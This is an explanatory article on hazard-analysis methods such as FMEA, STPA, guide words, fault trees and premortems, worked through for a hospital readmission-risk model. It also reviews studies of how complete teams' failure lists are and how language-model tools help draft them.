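Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, at first on military equipment and later on the space shuttle and nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe seven steps:

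1. List the steps of the process.
2. For each step, write down the ways it could go wrong. These are the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how often it is likely to occur.
5. Write down how anyone would notice, and score how hard the failure is to detect.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
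7. Decide what to do about each failure, starting with the highest numbers.

The scores need definitions, or everyone on the team will use their own. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, borrowed theirs from radiation oncology, where hospitals have long had to run complicated and dangerous machines safely. The ends of their scales are:

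| Score | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect | Fewer than 1 case in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 goes unnoticed |
| 10 | Catastrophic | More than 1 case in 20 | More than 1 failure in 5 goes unnoticed |

A high detectability score has to mean that a failure is hard to notice. Rismani and colleagues reverse the scale in their summary, which would put the failures that are easiest to catch at the top of the list. Mercolli's team also recommends ignoring existing checks in the first round of scoring, so that confidence in them does not bias the result.

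At the hospital, the process might have five steps. Ward staff enter the patient's details, the records system passes them to the model, and the model calculates a score. A clinician then offers the programme to anyone who scores above 20%, and the programme's staff arrange the calls and visits. The team should include people who do each of these jobs as well as the model's developers. Part of their table might look like this, with severity (S), occurrence (O) and detectability (D) in that order:

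| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | How anyone would notice | S, O, D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter details | Two patients' records are swapped | A high-risk patient gets a low score and no offer | Similar names | A nurse or the patient questions the history | 8, 3, 8 | 192 |
| Calculate score | Every score is half what it should be | Of 1,000 patients, 100 drop below 20% and lose the offer | Coding mistake | The number of offers falls by two-thirds | 7, 2, 3 | 42 |
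| Calculate score | The score is low, and the patient does not come back but becomes seriously ill at home | A sick patient gets no help | The training data count only returns to this hospital | Nothing in the hospital's records would show it | 8, 5, 10 | 400 |
| Make offer | The offer comes after the patient has gone home | Support starts a few days late | Nobody reads the scores at weekends | Someone compares the dates of discharge and offer | 3, 8, 8 | 192 |
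| Arrange support | A correctly flagged patient loses a follow-up appointment | The patient returns, but would have stayed well with the appointment | The outpatient clinic assumes that the programme replaces it | The return looks like a correct prediction | 8, 7, 10 | 560 |

The occurrence scale does not suit every row. A coding mistake that halves the scores affects every patient or none, so the team has to score the chance that it happens at all.

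The model's prediction is right in two of the rows, the illness at home and the lost appointment. A team that asked only how each step could malfunction would probably have missed both. At every step, the team also needs to ask who could end up worse off if the step works as designed.

Mercolli and his colleagues published an example that omits that extra question. They analysed a generic hospital process in which a model examines a scan, for instance to find tumours, and doctors use the result to choose a treatment. They listed three causes of a faulty prediction by the model. A hardware failure scored 5, an unsuitable input scored 30, and a model that was not robust scored 240, the highest in the analysis. (A model is not robust if tiny changes to an image can change its answer.) The last score was so high mainly because they assumed that nobody would notice the error. They meant the numbers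 only as an illustration and warn against reusing them. All three causes lead to a wrong output, so the model's part of the table has no row for an accurate prediction that leads to harm.

### The trouble with multiplying scores

Swapped records and late offers both score 192 in the hospital's table, although few people would call them equally serious. If the team decides that it underrated the severity of each by one point, late offers rise to 4 × 8 × 8 = 256, but swapped records rise only to 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. The minor failure now ranks above the serious one because an extra point of severity adds the product of the other two scores, which is 64 for late offers and 24 for swapped records.

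*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed" for reasons like this. The basic mistake is to treat ranks as quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. On the scales from radiation oncology, a failure with an occurrence score of 10 happens at least 500 times as often as one with a score of 1, but it counts only ten times as much in the product. For detectability, the real ratio is at least 2,000.

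*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) adds that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. No product falls between 900 and 1,000, and 24 different combinations give 120. *Enhanced Approach for Prioritisation of Failures in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Al-dalain, Beithou and colleagues, 2024) repeats this well-known criticism because organisations still multiply the scores.

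Several replacements exist:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add the three scores | One extra point always counts the same | Only 28 different totals, one of which 75 combinations share |
| Take the logarithm of the product | The numbers are less spread out | The failures stay in exactly the same order |
| Add powers of three (3^S + 3^O + 3^D) | 220 different values, so fewer ties | Values run up to 177,147 and are hard to interpret |
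| Use scales from 1 to 5 | People find the scores easier to assign | The other flaws remain in a milder form |
| Sort by severity, then occurrence, then detectability | A frequent nuisance cannot outrank a serious harm | An almost impossible disaster outranks a common, moderate harm |

Adding scores makes sense if each step up a scale multiplies the frequency by about the same amount, because adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the frequencies. The international standard for FMEA has included a version of this method since 2018. But Ciani and colleagues compared the formulas in the first three rows and concluded that each one fixes some problems and makes others worse.

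Sorting by severity first is probably the safest simple rule for a model that decides about people. In the hospital's table, this moves late offers from joint third place to last and the halved scores from last to fourth, while the lost appointment stays on top. The team should still read the whole list, because the team's scores are mostly guesses and another team might well choose different ones.

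### STPA: who controls what?

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an accident in which no part failed. Car ferries in Washington State came to a standstill because people could not drive their rental cars off the boats. To stop thieves, a rental company had fitted a device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, and the motion of the ferries had set off the devices. An engineer who checked the cars and the ferries separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

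STPA therefore begins with what people want to avoid, and looks for faults only at the end.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is anything that the people involved value and are not willing to lose. For the readmission model, the team might list three:

- L1: A patient dies or suffers an avoidable illness.
- L2: One group of patients gets less help than equally sick patients in another group.
- L3: The hospital pays for support that helps nobody.

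A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. It has to be something that the people who run the system can influence. A hospital can't control whether a patient lives alone, for example, but it can control whether anyone checks on that patient. Two hazards would be enough to start with:

- H1: A patient at high risk goes home without effective follow-up care (leads to L1 and L2).
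- H2: Support goes to patients whom it does not help (leads to L1 and L3).

The team restates each hazard as a constraint, a condition the system must satisfy to prevent it. Here the first constraint would be that every high-risk patient has effective follow-up care when they go home.

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming individual components in a hazard. If the team wrote "the model's predictions are inaccurate", it would keep returning to prediction errors in the rest of the analysis and never consider the lost appointment.

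**The control structure.** A controller is a person, organisation or machine that makes decisions about something else. It takes control actions, receives feedback, and has a model of what it is controlling, which engineers call its process model. Many accidents start with an incorrect process model. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that was still in the air when vibration in its legs produced a signal that it had touched down. The computer registered a landing and shut off the thrusters, and the spacecraft crashed.

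The team draws the controllers with the most authority at the top. As a table, the hospital's diagram would look like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | The model's threshold and the size of the programme | Set the threshold; pay for places | Monthly totals of offers and emergency returns |
| Model | Which patients clinicians offer support to | Flag patients above the threshold | None until someone retrains it |
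| Clinicians | Patients' care | Provide support; book follow-up appointments; decide when patients go home | What patients report before they leave |

Patients are at the bottom, although they can of course refuse an offer.

The hospital's rules determine whether the model belongs in the first column. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) point out in *From Silos to Systems* that a decision-support tool becomes a controller if an organisation requires its staff to follow it. The readmission model is a controller because clinicians make the offer to everyone above the threshold.

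The diagram already shows that if the model overlooks a certain kind of patient, nobody at the hospital would be able to tell. Clinicians never learn what happened to patients who went home without a flag, and managers see only totals.

**Unsafe control actions.** The team now takes each control action and asks when it would lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities: the action does not happen, it happens when it shouldn't or in the wrong form, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Two of the hospital's control actions give these results:

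| | Clinicians provide support | Managers set the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A high-risk patient gets no support because earlier admissions were at another hospital (H1) | Managers leave the threshold alone after a new clinic has changed what the scores mean (H1, H2) |
| Wrongly given | A patient gets support in place of an appointment that would have helped more (H1, H2) | Managers choose 40% while clinicians still take "no flag" to mean a risk below 20% (H1) |
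| Mistimed | Support starts a week after the patient goes home (H1) | Managers lower the threshold before there are enough places, so high-risk patients have to wait (H1) |
| Wrong duration | Support stops after ten days although the patient still needs it (H1) | Managers keep a temporary 40% threshold after places have become free (H1) |

The decision to send a patient home needs a column too, because clinicians may discharge people a day early once they know a nurse will call.

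Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe action as a sentence with five parts: who acts, the type of problem, the action, the context, and the hazard it leads to. For example, "managers (who) set (type) a threshold of 40% (action) while clinicians still take 'no flag' to mean a risk below 20% (context), which leads to H1 (hazard)". The context is the important part because a 40% threshold is not dangerous in itself. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of problem as provably complete, meaning that every unsafe action belongs to one of them, but the team still has to think of the contexts.

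The team lists an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard might not work. Safeguards can also cause harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to machine-learning software, gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. If the hospital had a rule that withheld a score when a blood test was missing, patients who rarely get blood tests might never be flagged.

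**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen and how a safe action could fail to have its intended effect. For example, a clinician may correctly make an offer to a patient, but the programme can't reach the patient because it has an old phone number.

In the story for the 40% threshold, clinicians have learned that patients without a flag have a risk of 10% or less, so they no longer book follow-up appointments for them. In winter the programme runs short of staff and can take only 50 of every 1,000 patients. Managers raise the threshold to 40%, which produces exactly 50 offers, all to patients who score 60%. The 100 patients who score 30% no longer have a flag. Clinicians assume that their risk is low and send them home with neither the programme nor an appointment, which leaves them worse off than before the hospital had a model. Even with an ordinary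 appointment, 30 of them would have returned as emergencies, and the number will probably be higher without one.

The records are correct, the scores are accurate, the software applies the threshold that managers chose, and every flagged patient gets an offer. A team doing an FMEA of the five steps would probably find no failure to list, because each step works and setting the threshold isn't one of them. A very alert team might still question the threshold, but a team using STPA would do so as a matter of routine, because managers are on the diagram and the threshold is one of their control actions.

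Based on this scenario, the hospital should require that clinicians see the patient's estimated risk as well as the flag, and that anyone above 20% who does not get a place keep the appointment.

Many beginners get stuck at this last stage. Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, has since developed a more formal procedure for it in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025). The procedure gives scenarios a fixed structure and helps reviewers find gaps.

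### An STPA of a real early-warning model

*From Silos to Systems* describes the published case closest to the readmission example. A team in the Netherlands was developing a linear regression model to warn doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies before the doctors suspected it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon listed four losses: a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation, and a breach of privacy. They then examined data collection, model development and clinical use separately.

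Rismani and colleagues found unsafe actions in more than one of these stages. For instance, the people who prepared the data could choose the wrong clinical variables, and a false alarm could mislead a doctor. One hazard was that a doctor could misdiagnose the baby, for example by not understanding the reason for an alarm and ordering the wrong test. The researchers note that this danger could remain even if the model passed an audit of its accuracy or fairness. They also identified a type of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which existing safeguards no longer fit after developers retrain a model or an organisation uses it more widely.

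The analysis is limited as evidence because it relied mainly on a published paper about the project and a preliminary meeting with its developer and data scientist, and one person did most of the work. It shows that STPA can produce a sensible list for a clinical prediction model, but not that the list made any baby safer. One of the hazards was a model or output that "does not meet performance requirements". Wording like this directs attention back to the model's errors, although the other hazards made up for it here.

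### Guide words and fault trees

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) dates from the 1960s. A team takes each function of a system and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to think of ways the system could depart from what its designers intended.

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, used a version for computer systems called SHARD, which has five guide words. Applied to the moment when a readmission score reaches the ward, they give:

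- Omission: no score arrives.
- Commission: a score arrives for a patient who is not going home.
- Early: the model calculates the score before staff have entered the latest diagnosis.
- Late: the score arrives after the patient has left.
- Value: the screen shows 6% instead of 60%.

A team could get through these in minutes, and the FMEA table missed the "early" case. But guide words only help find departures from the intended design. If the hospital chose the wrong outcome to predict, a model that predicts it perfectly matches the design, so no guide word will reveal the problem.

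Stefanakos and colleagues were designing a two-armed robot to support patients who lack the strength to hold their position during breast X-rays. They worked with radiographers, engineers and patient representatives to divide the procedure into eight stages. They applied the guide words to each stage, then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by radiographers and patients. They rated each deviation high, medium, low or "annoyance" instead of multiplying scores. They rated a hazard high if it had a direct or credible path to harm, as an unintended X-ray exposure does.

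Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions and misreadings of what the robot was doing, rather than broken components. For example, a radiographer might approve a position before the patient had settled into it. The team added requirements, including a waiting period after each change of posture. The finding is plausible, but it is partly a result of the methods, because two of the five guide words are about timing and the researchers deliberately limited the STPA to human error. The robot is still a prototype, so nobody can yet compare the list with what goes wrong in a clinic.

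In a fault tree, the team starts from one bad outcome and works backwards. An "or" gate means that any one of several causes is enough, and an "and" gate means that all of them must happen together. A small tree for hazard H1 would say that a high-risk patient goes home without effective care if any of these is true:

- The score is much too low **and** no clinician notices.
- The offer comes too late **and** nobody contacts the patient at home.
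- The programme replaces a better appointment.

The last branch has no "and", so nothing stands between the cause and the harm. The team should begin there.

Mercolli and colleagues drew a tree for their scanning example and found an "and" gate at the most important point. A wrong model output led to a wrong prescription only if the doctors also failed to recognise the error. They concluded that careful checks by doctors could in principle make up for an unreliable model, although they recommend more than one barrier.

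The protection an "and" gate provides depends on whether the two failures are independent. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 scores are much too low. If clinicians overlook 10% of these errors, 5 patients are affected. But clinicians who have learned to trust the model might overlook 80%, which would affect 40 patients. The tree looks the same in both cases, even though the result depends heavily on a correlation that the team may have no data on, as with the mortgage securities.

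### Which method suits which model?

FMEA suits a process with a clear order of steps, where things can break or people can make mistakes. At the hospital, these steps are entering data, transferring it and calculating the score. STPA is better when several people and systems influence one another, and a team can start it before the model exists, while changes are still easy to make. Guide words work well for checking data flow. A fault tree is most useful when several safeguards protect against one feared outcome.

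STPA can take a lot of work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They built software in which a language model drafts these lists and an engineer removes the entries that do not apply. A team without such software can begin with the worst loss and extend the analysis later.

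The analysis can take modest effort. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. If Google had known about the defects they found from the start, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that is a judgement made in hindsight. Mylius applied the method to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and found that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

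For the readmission model, the team could sensibly start with a small STPA, limited to H1 and the control actions of managers and clinicians, and then do an FMEA of the data steps. The STPA may change the process, for instance by adding a rule about who keeps a follow-up appointment, and if the team had done the FMEA first, it would have to redo it. The team should also revisit both lists whenever the hospital retrains the model, moves the threshold or uses the scores for a new purpose.

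## How complete are such lists, and what makes them more complete?

When the hospital's team finishes its FMEA and STPA, it has a long table of failures but can't tell from the table what is missing. One way to find out is to have a second team analyse the same process and compare the results. A few researchers have done this in hospitals, mostly with FMEA and mostly for medicines. Similar experiments on predictive models are hard to find, so the evidence has to come from these hospital studies.

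### Two teams, one process

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, recruited two teams of seven health professionals from two English teaching hospitals. Each team met four times for 90 minutes to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The wrong dose of these drugs can damage a patient's kidneys or hearing.

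Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, even though Shebl matched them generously. For example, Shebl counted a doctor not checking the laboratory's culture results before starting treatment as the same failure as nobody sending a sample to the laboratory.

The differences probably came largely from who was on each team. The first team included a laboratory manager, and its map of the process showed laboratory analysis as a separate step. The second team included four pharmacists, and its map had two pharmacy reviews.

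The teams also disagreed about which failures mattered most. Their risk priority numbers differed for all 17 shared failures. Giving the drug at the wrong time scored 100 with one team and 576 with the other. No failure appeared in both teams' top five, so a hospital that fixed only the top five would have worked on entirely different problems depending on which team it asked.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) then compared the lists with incidents that staff had reported at the same hospitals. The teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 of the 22 relevant reports from a three-year period. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, and in the last two a doctor had prescribed the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of a drip.

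Forgetting a dose was the most common failure in the database. The reports were from January 2006 to January 2009, before the researchers recruited the teams, so someone who spent an hour reading the hospitals' own records could have added this failure to the list.

The 59% figure is an unreliable measure of how complete the lists were. With only 22 reports, the true share of reported incidents that the teams had foreseen could plausibly be anywhere from under 40% to almost 80%. Staff also report only a small part of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a hospital's reporting system picked up about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found by reading patients' notes. If the failures that staff tend not to report are also the ones they tend not to think of, the lists were less complete than the 59% suggests.

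A study from Sri Lanka looks much more encouraging. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) divided 13 hospital pharmacists into two teams, which analysed how their department dispenses medicines to outpatients. The teams found 48 and 42 failures. The paper reports that 69 of these 90 were shared, which must count many failures twice, because the second team found only 42. The paper's table combines the lists into 42 distinct failures, of which both teams found 24, the first team alone found 10, and the second team alone found 8.

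Anjalee and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that FMEA is reliable, but the two teams would probably have written similar lists even if both lists had large gaps. All 13 participants were pharmacists in the same department who had attended the same safety workshop five months earlier, and the same researcher led both teams' discussions. The teams still scored the failures differently. For example, one team gave counting out the wrong quantity of a medicine a score of 40 out of 100, and the other gave it 16.

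### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, asked 21 students in three groups of seven to analyse the software of a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system. Each group used FMEA, STPA and fault trees, each on a different system, and wrote down the software's safety requirements.

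| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA's recall of 44% is its share of the requirements that the students reported, not of all the requirements there were to find. The researchers divided each method's count by the number of requirements that all the groups had reported, and the three methods' figures add up to 1. A requirement that nobody thought of does not lower any of these figures.

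The STPA lists were about a third longer than the FMEA lists and took about a quarter more time, so the extra time may explain much of the difference. The comparison also covers only nine lists, all by beginners. Sulaman found that the two methods gave similar results in a case study of one collision-avoidance system for cars.

The better reason to use both methods is that they address different questions, as they did with the hospital's 40% threshold. Few organisations use both. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, 49 of which used a single method, usually FMEA.

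### How to estimate what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many failures neither team found. Suppose that one team lists 40 failures and another lists 50, and that 20 are on both lists. The first team has found 20 of the second team's 50 failures, or 40%. If the teams worked independently and every failure was equally easy to find, the first team has probably found about 40% of all the failures there are. Its 40 failures are then 40% of the total, so the total is 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70, which leaves 30 that neither has found. The general formula is:

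estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) ÷ number of failures on both lists

Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many in a second catch are marked. If few are, the lake must contain many more fish than they have caught.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to a London service whose pharmacists look after patients on warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Five staff spent six hours on a health-care version of FMEA and found 72 risks. A second group with the same mix of jobs spent two hours on a structured what-if technique, in which facilitators ask what would happen if each step went wrong, and found 61. The researchers counted partial matches between the two lists as half and estimated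 190 risks in all.

The same calculation for the other two studies gives very different results:

| Study | Length of the two lists | On both lists | Found in all | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl, antibiotics | 50 and 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 | 64 |
| Potts and colleagues, warfarin | 72 and 61 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 | about 80 |
| Anjalee and colleagues, dispensing | 34 and 32 after merging | 24 | 42 | 45 | 3 |

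The estimates depend heavily on what counts as the same failure. When two researchers in the warfarin study first matched the lists separately, they agreed only moderately. The estimate would have been about 150 if they had counted partial matches as full matches, and about 260 if they had ignored them.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, which is never true. Suppose a process has 50 obvious failures and 200 obscure ones. Each team finds 80% of the obvious failures and 10% of the obscure ones, so each lists 40 + 20 = 60. If which ones they find is down to chance alone, the lists share 32 obvious failures and 2 obscure ones. The formula gives a total of 60 × 60 ÷ 34, or about 106. The teams have found 86 different failures and would conclude that about 20 are missing, when the real number is 164.

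The worst case is a failure that neither team could have thought of. Such failures appear on neither list, so the formula would give the same estimate whether the process had ten of them or a thousand.

In the warfarin study, for example, staff interviews, minutes of board meetings and investigations of past incidents pointed to poor communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but both groups' lists barely mentioned it. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although the clinics take blood from patients. They also did not consider that a patient's paper record might differ from the electronic one.

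Both groups had worked from the same map, which showed only the tasks that the service controlled. According to Potts and colleagues, the most serious risks arose when patients moved from one service to another, which the map did not cover. Someone in one workshop asked whether patients understood their treatment, but the question did not fit any step on the map, so the group set it aside and left it off the final list.

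The hospital could easily repeat this mistake with its readmission model. If two teams work from a diagram that ends at discharge, they may agree almost perfectly and both overlook the clinic about to open nearby.

The estimate can also be too high, for instance if the teams divide the work and therefore overlap less than chance would predict. The exact number is therefore not very reliable. A large estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a small one from two similar teams is weak evidence that the list is nearly complete. A second team is most useful when it has different people, draws its own map and does not see the first list until it has finished its own.

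### Premortems

Several other methods are supposed to produce a fuller list. Researchers can test such a method by counting the items it adds, judging their quality, or checking whether the system causes less harm once in use. Most studies don't go beyond the first two tests, and some measure only how participants feel about their plan.

The premortem is the method that has been tested in the most experiments. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized it in a magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), where he argued that projects often fail because people are reluctant to voice their doubts during planning. In a premortem, the leader describes the plan, then announces that it has failed completely. Each person silently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until nobody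 has any left. The manager then uses the list to improve the plan.

The silent writing keeps the most talkative people from steering everyone else. People also find it easier to criticise a plan when they are asked to imagine that it has failed and explain why. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, retells one of Klein's examples, in which a team was building software for planning air campaigns. A member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the program would run too slowly on the laptops soldiers used in the field.

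Klein supported the method with a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein described this as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons. However, *The premortem* points out that the researchers never assessed whether the reasons were any good, so the experiment shows only that people listed more of them.

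In 2010 Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for locking down a university during a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (*Premortem*, 2020) found a similar fall among 53 students who assessed a response to a computer security breach. Lower confidence is useful when people start out overconfident, as they often do, but neither result shows that the students had identified the right problems.

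The best evidence on quality comes from an experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, which Gallop and Bischoff published in 2016. Teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and the others ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both.

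The plan was based on a real project, so the panel could also check the lists against serious problems that the project's planners had failed to foresee. The premortem teams found more of these too. Checking for such problems is a much better test than counting items, although it covers only one project. Gallop (2018), in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better than brainstorming in three of the study's hypothesis tests.

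Only one of these experiments measured what happened afterwards. In *Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017), 52 army cadets worked in teams on six short field exercises. Teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls than teams that used the standard military method, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercise. That is encouraging, but cadets see the result of a bad plan within minutes, while a hospital might not learn for years that its model had led it to help the wrong patients.

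In two further experiments, Peabody compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. The premortem produced more reasons in only one experiment. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both, so the wording of the question may matter as much as the number of answers.

### What a premortem can miss

Premortems also seem to encourage people to blame things they cannot control. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran four studies in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Compared with people who imagined success, those who imagined failure gave more reasons such as bad luck or the weather and fewer involving their own skill or effort. They were less confident, but no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

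These participants worked alone on personal goals, so a project team might behave differently. Still, the hospital's developers could easily write "a bad flu season" and "the wards ignored the scores" before "we chose the wrong outcome to predict". For each outside cause, the person leading the exercise could ask what the team could have done about it before launch.

The largest collection of real premortems comes from contractors who run nuclear sites for the US Department of Energy. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) describes 39 of them, which averaged about three hours each and found 1,232 risks in total. On the projects that later compiled a full risk register, 313 of the 425 entries (74%) came from the premortem. The other 112 came from later reviews in which staff went through each part of the project, often with lists of topics to consider.

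EFCOG concludes that premortems find risks "far more efficiently" than other methods. The data cannot establish this, because the premortem always came first and so was credited with all the easy-to-find risks. The 112 risks added later were about as likely to be serious as those the premortems found, so the premortems missed serious risks as well as minor ones.

The facilitators at these sites told people that the project was far over budget and years late, with lawsuits under way. A story like this will lead people to list reasons for delays and overspending. But people who imagine a spectacular failure are unlikely to think of a readmission model that accurately predicts the wrong outcome, because such a model could arrive on time, cost what the hospital expected and pass every review.

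The hospital would do better to run several short premortems, each with a specific failure:

- "Readmissions have fallen, but more patients are dying at home."
- "The scores are accurate, and patients in the programme are doing worse than before."
- "The model worked well until March, and nobody noticed that it had stopped."

These correspond to a bad proxy, a harmful action and a correlation breakdown. No trial has tested this version, but it follows from Peabody's finding that different prompts produce different kinds of reasons.

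### Lists of known harms

A taxonomy of harms gives a team categories to work through, so that it does not have to rely on whatever comes to mind. Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, sort the harms that earlier researchers had described into five groups. With examples from the readmission model, they are:

| Type of harm | What it could mean for the readmission model |
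|---|---|
| Allocative (people lose a resource or an opportunity) | A sick patient gets no place in the programme |
| Quality of service (the system works less well for some people) | Scores are less accurate for patients whose earlier records are in another country |
| Representational (the system reinforces a demeaning view of a group) | Staff come to see "high risk" patients as people who do not look after themselves |
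| Interpersonal (relationships, privacy or personal safety suffer) | A relative answers the nurse's call and learns about a diagnosis |
| Social system (society as a whole is affected) | Other hospitals copy the model, and the same patients miss out everywhere |

A team that had thought only about who gets a place might never have considered the phone call. The later reviews at the nuclear sites suggest that lists of topics can help, since they found 112 risks that the premortems had missed. But EFCOG notes that the staff may have found more risks because they knew more about their projects by then.

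Taxonomies are built from harms that someone has already noticed, so they are least useful for new ones. They can also look finished once a team has written something in every row, even if the entries are vague or the team missed the worst problem, which belonged in a row they had already filled.

### Records of past incidents

The omitted doses show most clearly why it helps to read incident reports before the first meeting. At a hospital, the team would look for reports of earlier problems with discharge, follow-up appointments and risk scores of any kind. Investigations of single incidents can be even more useful than incident counts, as in the warfarin study, because they often follow a patient from one service to another.

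Public collections such as the AI Incident Database add cases from other organisations. They depend largely on press reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a wrongful arrest than about a patient who should have had a call from a nurse but didn't get one.

A more basic limit of all such records is that they contain only failures that someone has recognised. The patients whom the cost-based health algorithm passed over could not know that an equally sick patient with higher bills had got a place, so no database of complaints would have contained that failure. An absence of incidents is therefore weak evidence that a model does not rely on a bad proxy, and even weaker evidence that its predictions are not self-fulfilling.

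### People who live with the decisions

The participants in the three hospital comparisons were doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers, administrators and software developers, and no team included a patient. This may help explain why the warfarin groups paid so little attention to whether patients understood their treatment, but none of the studies tested this by comparing teams with and without patients.

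The argument for asking patients is that they see parts of the process that staff do not. A patient who works nights could tell the hospital that a nurse who calls at ten in the morning will never reach them, and another might say that they hang up on unknown numbers. Patients who never got an offer are harder to find but probably more useful, because only they know what happened after a low score.

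Staff members' experience of the process also matters. In the Sri Lankan study, 12 of the 13 pharmacists agreed that the failures a team identifies depend on its members' experience. The nuclear sites sometimes invited a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who was likely to question what everyone else took for granted. For the readmission model, this could be a family doctor or a receptionist from the outpatient clinic.

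Even a representative committee can miss failure modes if it can dismiss whatever does not fit its diagram. The team should keep a separate list of the points it rules out of scope and reread it before launch. Potts and colleagues recommend something similar, because the most important omission in their study came from a scope decision made before either workshop began.

### Language models as list-makers

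A language model can draft a list of hundreds of possible failures in minutes. The software described in the previous section uses a language model to fill in STPA tables, and other tools cover a broader range of harms.

Buçinca and colleagues (2023) built AHA! ("Anticipating Harms of AI"), a tool that pairs ways a planned use of AI could go wrong, such as a false alarm, with groups of people. For each pair, crowd workers and a language model describe a harm that might follow. The researchers collected 4,113 harms for five planned uses. The crowd and the model together produced more varied examples than either did alone.

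Nine professionals who work on responsible AI then reviewed the results and found harms and affected groups they thought they would otherwise have missed. They also warned that the tool could replace the work of thinking up harms with the work of reading through them, which may be just as demanding. At one minute per item, reviewing 4,113 items would take more than 68 hours.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested whether Farsight, a tool for people who build applications on language models, can improve its users' own judgement. It shows them news stories about similar systems that went wrong and suggests uses, affected groups and harms, which they can edit. In a study with 42 users, people were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. This is more valuable than a long list, although the users were working on generative applications and the study did not follow any of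 those applications into use.

The language models in both studies are now several generations old, and current ones would probably write more specific lists. But even a very capable model has to be given facts specific to this hospital, for example that its outpatient clinic cancels appointments for anyone in the support programme. The team will get more from the tool by supplying the process map, the incident reports and notes from conversations with patients.

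It should also avoid using the overlap formula on two lists from the same language model. Both lists come from the same training, so they will tend to share gaps, and the estimate of what is missing will be far too small. The same problem arises if both human teams use the same tool before they meet.

### What to do with limited time

Listing failures takes a lot of staff time. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) quotes an estimate that a typical FMEA in health care takes 96 hours, with eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. Many teams never start or never finish. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in which hospital staff proposed 19 topics but completed only 8 analyses. Seven of the others failed because the participants did not have time.

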